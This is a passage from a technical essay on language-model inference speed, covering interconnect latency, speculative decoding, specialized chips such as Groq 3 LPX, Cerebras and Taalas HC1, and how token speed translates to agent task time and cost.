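A large group of chips with slow exchanges can be faster than a small group with very fast ones. With 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, 128 chips that need 10 microseconds per exchange would run Llama-405B at about 220 tokens per second, while eight chips that need 0.2 microseconds would run it at about 80. The large group spends 3.8 milliseconds per token on exchanges, but its 16 times greater total bandwidth cuts the time spent reading the model from memory from 12.7 milliseconds to 0.8. At 30 TB/s per chip, the eight chips would be faster unless the large group's exchanges took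 less than about 4.4 microseconds each.

Real systems may not be able to match the delays LIMINAL assumes. Davies and colleagues based them on the fastest links in other kinds of hardware, such as Anton, a specialized computer. Erdil concludes from the code of NVIDIA's standard communication library that it needs 6.8 microseconds just to begin an all-reduce. This gap in assumed delays is probably the main reason the two models disagree so much. Erdil's full model gives Llama-405B a maximum of 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, including the speedup from a small model that predicts tokens in advance. His figure is a better guide to what an operator could get from ordinary software in early 2025, and LIMINAL's is a better guide to what the hardware would permit after a great deal of engineering.

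Chip designers may have neglected this problem. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) lists faster exchanges as one of two major improvements that the industry could have made years earlier. The paper argues for handing chip design over to AI, so Sankaralingam has a reason to stress what human designers missed, but LIMINAL's results do suggest that the exchanges deserved more attention.

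### What 10,000 tokens per second would take

LIMINAL's equation shows why Davies and colleagues do not expect better hardware alone to reach 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each token of Llama-405B could take at most 0.1 milliseconds, so each of the 378 exchanges would have to take less than 0.26 microseconds even if reading took no time. At 0.2 microseconds each, the exchanges would leave 0.024 milliseconds to read 405 GB, which would require each of 128 chips to read about 130 TB/s. Of the memories in the study, only SRAM comes close on an ordinary chip, at 117 TB/s, but each of those chips holds just half a gigabyte, so 128 of them could store less than a sixth of the model.

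DeepSeek-V3 is a much easier case. It has 61 layers, so it needs 183 exchanges per token. At 0.2 microseconds each, these would take 0.037 milliseconds and leave 0.063 milliseconds for reading. If the chips together had to read 61 GB, each would need about 7.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, slightly less than a B200 has today. This calculation ignores the KV cache and any uneven load among the experts, and nobody has shown such short delays across 128 AI chips. But the result suggests that for models of this kind, the main obstacle to 10,000 tokens per second is the delay per exchange.

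In his later talk, Sankaralingam estimates that established technology can reach 5,000 tokens per second, up from the study's 2,000. The one model in his table that reaches this speed on 128 chips is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its 116 billion parameters per token. He now says that reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second requires both new algorithms and more flexible hardware. At 50,000, each token could take only 20 microseconds. Unless it produced several tokens in each pass, a model with 61 layers and three exchanges per layer would have to complete each exchange in about 0.11 microseconds, and even that would leave no time for reading or arithmetic.

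## Using spare compute to take fewer serial steps

A chip decoding for one user spends most of each pass reading weights, so it could process five or ten tokens in about the same time as one. But while the model is generating text, the later tokens don't exist yet. The most common solution is to guess them using little compute, then check all the guesses in a single pass.

### Speculative decoding

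Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, borrowed the idea from ordinary processors, which start on instructions they will probably need before they know for certain. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the text and the large model checks it:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all k drafts in one pass. This gives its own probabilities for each of the k positions and for the position after them.
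3. The software goes through the drafts in order and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts.
4. The software picks one more token from the large model's probabilities, either to replace the rejected draft or to follow the last accepted one.

Each pass of the large model therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1.

Suppose the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q. The software accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, each with probability proportional to its p − q.

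For example, the draft model might give "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The draft model proposes "cat" 60% of the time, and the software keeps it in half of those cases, so "cat" appears 30% of the time. In the other half, the software replaces "cat" with "dog". It always keeps "dog" when the draft model proposes it, so "dog" appears 70% of the time (40% plus 30%). Both words appear as often as they would if the large model had written the text alone.

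In practice the text can still differ, because rounding errors depend on how many tokens the chip processes together. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that average answer length changed with batch size even without drafting.

If each draft has the same chance a of acceptance once the earlier ones have passed, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

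With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafts, this is

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.672 ÷ 0.2 = 3.4 tokens

A chain of reasoning 20,000 tokens long would then need about 6,000 passes of the large model. Drafting also takes time. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, then

speed-up = expected tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)

With c = 0.05, drafting four tokens per pass makes decoding 2.8 times as fast. The 70-billion-parameter model that generated 48 tokens per second on one H100 would generate about 134. Drafting eight tokens would raise the speed-up to 3.1, but drafting twenty would lower it to 2.5. This is because twenty draft steps take as long as a pass of the large model, while the average at this acceptance rate cannot exceed five tokens per pass.

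Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They attribute the gain to the many easy steps in hard language tasks, such as finishing a common phrase, which a small model can get right.

### When drafting stops paying off

Drafting cannot help if the acceptance rate is lower than c, the time for one draft step as a fraction of the time for a full pass. Even when the rate is higher, a fairly slow draft model can use up most of the gain. Liu, Yu and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter draft model, and Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. On school mathematics questions, the Llama model accepted 75% of the drafted tokens and Qwen3-8B accepted 81%. But Qwen3-8B gained much less speed, because each draft step took an estimated 37.5% of the time of a full pass, compared with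 12.5% for the Llama pair. By these figures, drafting three tokens before each full pass more than doubles the time per round for Qwen3-8B but adds only about 38% for the Llama model.

The other obstacle is that a busy machine has little compute to spare. With four draft tokens, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so it does about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token. This adds almost no time for one user. But the H100 in the earlier example has no spare compute once it processes 295 tokens per pass, which takes only 59 users if each supplies five tokens.

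Three tests from 2026 measured how the gain shrinks as more requests share the machine. Liu, Yu and colleagues used vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, with three drafts per request. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* allowed 48 drafted tokens per request, and *AgentSpec* timed a programming agent. All three used versions of EAGLE, a drafter that reads the large model's internal results and adds only a small layer.

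| Test | Speed-up with one request | Speed-up in larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues, mathematics | 1.73 | 1.21 with 128 requests |
| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, mathematics | 2.05 | 1.12 with 16 requests |
| *AgentSpec*, programming | over 2.5 | below 1 with more than 32 requests |

The advantage probably disappeared sooner in the second test because, with sixteen requests and 48 drafts each, the large model already has several hundred tokens to check.

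The same trade-off appears when the drafter proposes a tree of continuations instead of a single one. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a tree of 21 tokens raised the speed-up for Qwen3-8B with one request from 1.65 to 1.85. The large model rejected more than 90% of the tokens in the tree, and with 64 requests the system ran slower than with no drafting.

The best drafter also depends on the task. An *n-gram* drafter has no model of its own and copies phrases from earlier in the text. It was usually among the weakest methods, but its speed-up was up to twice that of EAGLE when an edited program repeated much of the original. Benchmarks therefore need realistic text. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) found that tests on random tokens overstated the throughput of speculative decoding by 23% on average.

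### Better guesses and more hardware

Most drafters write their tokens one at a time, so longer drafts take longer. In *DFlash*, Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) replaced the usual drafter with a small model that fills in a block of 16 tokens in one pass, guided by the large model's internal results. They reported speed-ups of up to 6.1 times for Qwen3-8B. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested DFlash independently and measured an average speed-up of 3.87 times when the model always output its most probable token, and 3.02 times when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Speed-ups on individual benchmarks ranged from 1.94 to 5.01 times, so 6.1 is closer to a best case than to what a user should expect.

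An operator can also run the draft model on a separate chip, as Kumar, Dao and May (2026) do in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*. While the large model checks one set of drafts, the draft model predicts how many the large model will accept and which token will come next. It then prepares new drafts for the most likely outcomes. If one of those outcomes occurs, the next drafts are ready immediately, and the term k × c disappears from the speed-up formula. In the example above, this would raise the speed-up from 2.8 to 3.4.

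Kumar and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s and the draft model on a fifth. For a single request, the system was nearly five times as fast as ordinary decoding and on average 30% faster than the strongest existing methods. If the fifth chip had instead held a share of the large model's weights, it could have cut the time spent reading them by at most a fifth, so it probably helped more by running the draft model. Kumar and colleagues add that speculative decoding is generally ineffective when only throughput matters.

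To gain speed, some systems accept drafts that the exact rule would reject. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026), one looser rule increased the number of tokens Qwen3-8B accepted per pass by a factor of 1.32, but it also made the answers 1.40 times as long, so the model needed slightly more passes than before. Most of the other rules saved passes on this benchmark, but those that saved the most also lost the most accuracy in separate tests.

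How much could an ideal drafter gain? Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, derived an upper limit for drafters that know the large model's probabilities in advance and take no time:

expected tokens per pass ≤ m × ln((P − b) ÷ m) + m + b

where

- P is the number of tokens the large model can check in one pass without slowing down
- m = (μ + μ₂) ÷ μ²
- b = 1 − 1 ÷ μ
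- μ is the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is
- μ₂ is the average of the squared logarithm of the chosen token's probability

If μ is 1 and μ₂ is 2 (values chosen for illustration), then m is 3 and b is 0. A system that can check 60 tokens per pass could produce at most 12 tokens per pass on average, and one that can check 600 could produce at most 19. Ten times the checking capacity therefore raises the limit by about seven tokens per pass.

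The proof assumes that the unpredictability of each token is independent of the text before it. Pankratov and Alistarh call this assumption unreasonable for real language, but the limit correlated well with the measured performance of EAGLE-3 on Llama models. The limit does not apply to a model that always picks its most probable token, because a perfect drafter could then predict every token.

### Models that write several tokens at once

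*Multi-token prediction* builds the drafter into the large model. During training, extra output layers learn to predict tokens further ahead, so the operator needs no separate draft model. If the main model checks these predictions by the exact rule, answer quality stays the same. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on difficult science questions. The acceptance rate was 92% for the first predicted token, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. They attribute the drop to the public version of the model, which includes only the first prediction module and reuses it for the later tokens.

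*Diffusion language models* start with a block of blank positions and fill in many of them in each pass, instead of writing one token at a time. They often revise the text over several passes. A model that fills 256 positions in 32 passes produces eight tokens per pass. However, the model chooses the tokens within a pass independently, so if a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", it might write "New Angeles". Using more passes reduces such errors but also reduces the time saved.

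According to Chen and colleagues, the diffusion models available for download usually write worse text than ordinary models, and need so many passes to maintain quality that they lose much of their speed advantage. In May 2025, Google reported that its experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second, excluding a start-up delay, and scored close to its small model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on several programming tests. On graduate-level science questions, however, Gemini Diffusion scored 40.4% and Flash-Lite 56.5%. DFlash avoids the loss of quality by using diffusion only for the drafts.

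### Running the two halves of a layer together

Engineers can also shorten the chain of dependent steps within each pass. In a standard layer, the feed-forward part has to wait for the result of attention:

y = x + attention(x), then output = y + feed-forward(y)

In the parallel design, both parts start from the same input:

output = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x)

The parallel design can halve the exchanges between chips, so Erdil's simple formula gives a top speed about 54% higher for the 70-billion-parameter example. Google measured a smaller gain on PaLM with 540 billion parameters, where the standard design took 14% longer per decoding step. In quality tests Google ran before training that model, the parallel design was slightly worse than the standard one at 8 billion parameters and no worse at 62 billion. Developers have to choose the parallel design before training because it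 changes what the layers calculate.

### Several lines of reasoning at once

A model can also divide the reasoning itself. In the simplest version, it makes several attempts at the same problem at once, and the software takes the most common answer. Eight 2,000-token attempts use as many tokens as one 16,000-token attempt, but with enough hardware they finish in an eighth of the time.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning were consistently more accurate than majority voting with the same number of tokens. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit of voting levelled off, while accuracy kept improving with longer chains. These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed rather than the time, so voting may still be the better choice for someone who needs an answer quickly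 and has chips to spare.

Splitting a task into different parts can save more time. The elapsed time is then

time = planning + longest part + combining the results

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans the work and starts three to five sub-agents, which search for information at the same time. Running the sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. According to Anthropic, such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. This suggests that the system uses nearly four times the compute of a single agent to answer up to ten times sooner, though the token figures are averages over general use and the speedup is a best case. Searching is unusually easy to divide because one search rarely depends on another's result. Anthropic found most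 programming tasks less suitable.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that some problems require a long chain of steps, however the work is divided. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, each cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The obvious way to find a cell's state after a thousand steps is to compute every step, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

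One definition of parallel and serial problems comes from circuit theory. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length and whose depth (the longest chain of gates) grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that length. If the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm, an input of a million symbols needs a circuit only twice as deep as an input of a thousand does. A problem that no such circuit can solve is *inherently serial*.

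Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. If such problems exist, Rule 110 is one of them, because any serial computation can be translated into it efficiently. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also place exact simulation of many moving bodies, mathematical question answering and some kinds of planning in this group, though the argument for mathematics is weaker and rests mainly on how its steps depend on each other.

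Language models have a fixed number of layers, which limits what they can compute in one pass. Earlier proofs showed that one pass of a transformer, the standard design, corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is, provided that the model's numbers have limited precision and its width grows no faster than a power of the input length. Such a model cannot solve inherently serial problems of every size in a single pass. It can solve them by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token sends the earlier results through all the layers again, but the number of passes has to grow with the size of the problem.

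Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that extra passes of a diffusion model do not have the same effect. A fixed-depth circuit can find any fixed-size answer that a diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network can find reliably, even if the model gets unlimited passes. The theorem assumes that the network has learned its training objective well. It does not cover answers that grow more complex with the problem, so it doesn't rule out a diffusion model that reasons at length by writing one block after another.

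These results concern the worst case. Many individual problems have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The results also leave room to gain some speed by using much more memory. For example, a single table look-up can replace eight steps of Rule 110, because a cell's value after eight steps depends on only 17 of the original cells. The table needs 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, entries, and each further step quadruples its size. A million times as much memory would allow only ten more steps per look-up.

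Speculative decoding can still make a long chain of reasoning three times as fast, because much of the text is easy to predict. At 3.4 tokens per pass, a system would need about 3,000 passes per second to reach 10,000 tokens per second, a speed that Davies and colleagues thought better hardware alone could not reach. But if the problem is inherently serial, the number of passes still grows with the size of the problem. Once the drafter guesses everything that is easy to guess, more hardware speeds up the answer only if it shortens each pass.

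## Chips built for speed and the speeds they reach

Designers can avoid the wait for HBM by keeping a model's weights in SRAM on the processor. But SRAM takes up more space than the DRAM in an HBM stack, because it normally needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. A processor of normal size can therefore hold only a small part of a large model.

To deal with this, NVIDIA links hundreds of small chips into one machine, Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, and Taalas builds one model's weights permanently into the circuit.

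### Groq 3 LPX: hundreds of small memories

NVIDIA obtained the LP30, the chip in its Groq 3 LPX system, through a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Each LP30 has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. NVIDIA gives its memory bandwidth as 150 TB/s, nearly 19 times that of a B200. An LP30 can therefore read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its much larger memory.

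A full rack has 256 of these chips. Together they hold 128 GB of data and read it at about 40 petabytes per second. Sending data from one chip to another takes 350 nanoseconds.

When chips exchange the short messages required to generate a single user's tokens, much of the delay usually comes before any data moves. NVIDIA explains that in many systems one chip has to request the data, another has to confirm that it is ready, and both may have to wait for other traffic on the same link.

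The LPX avoids most of these preparations because NVIDIA's compiler (the software that translates the program for the chips) plans the work before the program starts. It decides in which clock cycle each chip will calculate each result, and when each result will travel over which link. The receiving chip can use the data in the cycle it arrives. The compiler also splits results into 320-byte pieces. The chips send each piece as soon as it is ready, so they calculate and communicate at the same time.

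This plan works only if the chips stay synchronized. According to Tom's Hardware, the links correct small differences between the chips' clocks so they all follow one virtual clock. This resembles the separate clocks that the chip engineer proposed to Erdil. The compiler can also predict where the chip will get hot and spread the heat more evenly, and NVIDIA claims 10–11% more performance within the same heat limit.

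The design gives up memory capacity. A model with 31 billion parameters of one byte each needs at least 62 LP30s just to hold its weights, and one with a trillion parameters would need 2,000, or nearly eight racks. A single Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's newest, has 288 GB of memory, as much as 576 LP30s.

NVIDIA therefore sells the LPX for use with Rubin GPUs, and the work can be divided in three ways. The GPUs can process the prompt and leave all the decoding to the LPX. Alternatively, the GPUs can store the KV cache and compute the attention part of each layer, while the LPX computes the feed-forward part. Or the LPX can run a small draft model whose predicted tokens the GPUs check. By NVIDIA's own figures, the combination is three to five times as fast as Rubin alone for a model with two trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of stored text.

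### What Artificial Analysis measured

The best evidence for the LPX's speed comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested it with Gemma 4 31B, a dense model. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token prompt and 3,382 with a 10,000-token prompt. NVIDIA says that it and Artificial Analysis confirmed that the configuration did not reduce output quality.

The test conditions favoured the LPX. Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another to a private system, so the rack never served more than one user. It compared the result with public services that were also serving other customers, the fastest of which reached 870 tokens per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* also warns about this difference. Artificial Analysis normally tests services under concurrent load, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.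 The LPX is very fast for one user, but the test doesn't show how much of its fourfold lead would remain on a busy public service.

NVIDIA has published higher figures of its own. The same model reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second on the coding questions of SPEED-Bench, and it generated a fifth of the answers at more than 5,520. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA showed a demonstration running at 10,996 tokens per second. Igor Arsovski, the company's vice-president of hardware, told the audience that this number was "self-reported".

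### Why a token takes 290 microseconds

The rack's memory seems far too fast for the measured speed. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 31 GB, and reading it once takes

31 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (40 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second) = 0.8 microseconds

The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take another 0.2 microseconds at the rack's rated speed of 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. But at 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 291 microseconds, or about 375 times as long as reading the weights.

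The figure of 0.8 microseconds assumes that all 256 chips read at full speed the whole time. The layers have to run in turn, however, so a chip can help with the current layer only if it holds part of that layer's weights. If each layer sat on a single chip, only one chip would be reading at any moment, and the whole model would take

31 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (150 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 207 microseconds

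Four chips per layer would cut this to 52 microseconds, and 64 chips per layer to about 3.

Spreading each layer over more chips requires more communication. Suppose the model has 60 layers with three exchanges each, as in the LIMINAL model. If every exchange took a single trip of 350 nanoseconds, the 180 exchanges would take 63 microseconds. The links connect pairs of chips, so an exchange among many chips usually needs several trips. With three trips per exchange, the total would be 189 microseconds. Adding 52 microseconds for reading gives 241, which is close to the measured time, though other divisions of the model would fit about as well. The many small operations inside each layer could easily account for the rest.

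The LPX ran as fast on long prompts as on short ones, which supports this explanation. Reading a KV cache ten times as long would have slowed a machine limited by memory bandwidth, so bandwidth was probably no longer the main limit.

The 291 microseconds may also be an average over passes that produce several tokens each. If the system drafted tokens and accepted three per pass, a pass would take about 870 microseconds. The spread of speeds in NVIDIA's coding test suggests that the system did draft, because without drafting an easy token takes as long as a hard one. The demonstration at 10,996 tokens per second also suggests drafting, because it allowed only 91 microseconds per token. If each pass produced one token, the exchanges would take at least 63 of those microseconds on the assumptions above.

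### Cerebras: one wafer as one chip

Chip factories print many processors on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. *Cerebras*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, describes the company's third-generation chip, the WSE-3, which covers more than 46,000 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM. A wafer always has some defects, so Cerebras designed the chip to bypass faulty cores.

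At one byte per weight, a 31-billion-parameter model fits on one WSE-3 but needs 62 LP30s. The two approaches have similar bandwidth. At Hot Chips, Cerebras presented a new system, the CS4, with three wafers per rack. The company said the CS4 has 43 PB/s of memory bandwidth and produces tokens twice as fast as the current CS-3.

Keeping everything on one wafer avoids links between separate chips, but data still has to cross the silicon. If the cores form a square grid, each side has about 950 of them. At 1 GHz, a message that spent one cycle at each core would take almost a microsecond to cross the wafer, longer than a single trip between two LP30s. Software can shorten most of these paths by placing the parts of a calculation next to each other.

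Memory capacity is again the weakness, since a model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs a pipeline of 23 wafers. But each wafer reads its share of the weights so quickly that the model can still run fast for a single user.

OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware for two models. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a lightweight programming model, which ran at over 1,000 tokens per second when OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that a later improvement of about 30% raised the speed to over 1,200 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

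The second is much larger. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company then called its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) says the fast version has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. If so, none of the speed comes from using a smaller model or less precise numbers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that only selected customers have access. The 750 figure comes from the companies themselves and is a maximum, not a typical speed.

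The website AI Prompt Packs reports that Artificial Analysis, in an independent test, measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on Cerebras hardware. That would be 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which uses GPUs. The number is plausible beside OpenAI's, but because the report is second-hand, it deserves less weight than a result that Artificial Analysis published itself.

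### Taalas HC1: a model in the wiring

The startup Taalas goes furthest in removing the memory. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by its chief executive, Bajic, presents the HC1, a chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024. The factory sets the weights in the chip's wiring, where the circuits use them directly. The article *Hardwired* explains that a small amount of SRAM holds the data that has to change, such as the KV cache.

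Taalas reports that its HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, measured in its own laboratory with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Financial Express (2026) gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960 depending on conditions. Unlike the LPX, the HC1 has had a public demonstration since its launch, so anyone can see how fast it is. On the same model, Cerebras reaches about 1,900 tokens per second, and Taalas claims to be 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200.

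The speed comes with some loss of quality. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas stored its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU. *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the chip's evaluation, describes the effect on quality as clear. The next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

The chip also cannot switch to another model. Its owner can adjust the length of text it handles and add *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour, but any other change requires a new chip. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months, because only two of the chip's metal layers change. That is fast for chip manufacturing, but leading developers release new models every few months, so a hard-wired model could be out of date soon after it arrives. AMD announced in August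 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes early obsolescence as the main risk of the purchase.

The HC1 comes closer than any other product to the machine in the clock-rate debate, which had a separate circuit for every weight. At 17,000 tokens per second, it takes 59 microseconds per token, or about 1.8 microseconds for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. If the chip runs at 1 GHz, that is about 1,800 cycles per layer, compared with the ten that the engineer had allowed. Putting the weights in the wiring removes the wait for memory, but each layer still has to add up thousands of products, move the results across the chip and compare the new token with the earlier text.

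Nobody has yet shown this approach with a large model. *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on many chips. The model has 61 layers, so at that speed each layer would have 1.4 microseconds, including any travel between chips. Davies and colleagues allowed 1.5 microseconds for a single exchange in a large group, so the simulation must assume much shorter delays, fewer exchanges or several tokens per pass. Taalas plans to make a chip version of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, in the winter of 2026.

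### Special chips beside ordinary services

Most people use language models at far lower speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* lists 58 tokens per second for Grok 4.6, a frontier model from xAI, and 35 for Gemma 4 31B on ordinary services. OpenAI's claim of a 14-fold speed-up implies about 54 tokens per second for the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, claims an 11-fold speed advantage over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 runs at about 68.

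Operators can also get more speed from ordinary hardware. *The Sol Also Rises* puts the fast mode of OpenAI's Codex at about 100 tokens per second and that of Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150. Diffusion models can be faster still. Willison tried a small one, DiffusionGemma, on NVIDIA's free service and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second.

The table separates companies' claims and private tests from measurements of public services. The Groq row for Llama 3.1 8B comes from Artificial Analysis' *Groq*, which covers Groq's existing service, not the new NVIDIA rack.

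| Model | Hardware or service | Tokens per second for one user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Company's laboratory test |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 10,996 | Company's demonstration |
| Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, private system, one request at a time |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,200 | Company's figure for its service |
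| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Company's figure, limited preview |
| Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt | Fastest public service | 870 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Groq | 645 | Artificial Analysis, public service |
| Grok 4.6 | Ordinary service | 58 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary service | 35 | Artificial Analysis |

Larger models run more slowly, but the drop is smaller than one might expect. The Cerebras figures are the easiest to compare because the hardware is similar throughout. Speeds range from about 1,900 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters to at most 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 870 for Gemma 4 31B probably also comes from Cerebras hardware, since ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) takes that service to be a Cerebras CS-3.

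One reason is that the largest models are usually mixtures of experts. The design also speeds up small models. On Groq's service, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs at 891 tokens per second and Llama 3.1 8B at 645. The OpenAI model has more than twice as many parameters, but it uses fewer than 4 billion of them for each token.

A model's size is a poor guide to its speed on ordinary services. Gemma 4 31B is slower than Grok 4.6, even though the bandwidth of a single H100 would allow Gemma about 108 tokens per second at one byte per weight. Its speed depends on how many chips the provider uses and how many customers share them. Part of the speedup from special hardware therefore comes from not sharing it. Gemma ran almost 100 times as fast on the private LPX as on an ordinary service, while OpenAI claims at most a 14-fold gain for Sol.

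The fastest models in the table are much less capable than the frontier models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, Gemma 4 31B scores 19 and Grok 4.6 scores 44. For a hard problem, a user might prefer Grok at 58 tokens per second to Gemma at 3,431.

### From faster tokens to faster tasks

When a task consists only of writing, doubling the token speed nearly halves the time it takes. NVIDIA gives the example of a programming agent (a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor) that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code. At 3,431 tokens per second, this takes about 1.5 seconds. NVIDIA says the most popular agent programs run at closer to 60 tokens per second, and at that speed the same output takes about 83 seconds.

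The reported test of Kimi K2.6 shows a similar gain for a complete answer. Cerebras hardware took 5.6 seconds to answer a programming request with 10,000 tokens of input, while Kimi's official service took 163.7 seconds, 29 times as long. The request involved no waiting for other programs.

Agents usually do have to wait. After writing some code, an agent may run tests, search the web or query a database, and it can't decide on its next step until the result arrives. At Hot Chips, NVIDIA described decoding as the largest part of an agent's computing time, but that leaves out the time that its tools take. The time for one step is roughly

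time per step = time to read the new input + tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time for tools

The next table applies this to an agent that writes 5,000 tokens per step, with three illustrative waiting times for tools. It leaves out the time to read the input.

| Time for tools | 60 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second | 3,431 tokens per second | 17,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
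| 5 seconds | 88 s | 12 s | 6 s | 5 s |
| 30 seconds | 113 s | 37 s | 31 s | 30 s |
| 5 minutes | 383 s | 307 s | 301 s | 300 s |

With 30 seconds of tool time, going from 60 to 750 tokens per second makes the step about three times as fast, but going from 750 to 17,000 saves only another six seconds. Amdahl's law applies again, because faster decoding cannot shorten the tool time. The agent spends 74% of the step writing at 60 tokens per second and only 18% at 750. Beyond that speed, an engineer would gain more by making the tests run faster than by buying a faster chip for the model.

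The time spent reading the input also matters, especially for agents that make many short requests. Artificial Analysis found that Llama 3.1 8B on Groq's service took 0.88 seconds to produce its first token. A 300-token reply then takes another 0.47 seconds at 645 tokens per second. Doubling the decoding speed would shorten the total from 1.35 to 1.11 seconds, or only 17%.

A faster model can also change how people organize their work. OpenAI uses the fast version of Sol to investigate faults in its own systems, where engineers read logs, form a guess and choose the next check. Each check depends on the last, so shorter waits lead to an earlier repair. OpenAI also says that research teams that used to start experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning could complete several rounds in a working day. That is realistic if the model's searching, reading and writing took up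 most of the night, but the results will still arrive the next morning if the experiment itself runs for eight hours.

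## Few fast copies or many slow ones

The Groq rack that generated 3,431 tokens per second for one user used 256 chips for that one conversation. The same chips could have served many conversations more slowly. With a fixed number of chips, running one copy faster leaves fewer chips for other copies.

A copy here means one stream of text in progress, such as a conversation or an agent's task. Copies in the same batch share one set of weights, so an extra copy only needs memory for its own KV cache. The cost of a token is

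cost per token = number of chips × price per chip-second × time per token ÷ batch size

An H100, which Erdil prices at $2 an hour, can run the 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights. With one user and 4,000 tokens of text, it writes 47 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about $11.80. With seven users, the most that fit in memory, each gets 42 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about $1.90. Each user gets text about a tenth more slowly, but the chip produces about six times as much in total.

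### What the fastest setting costs

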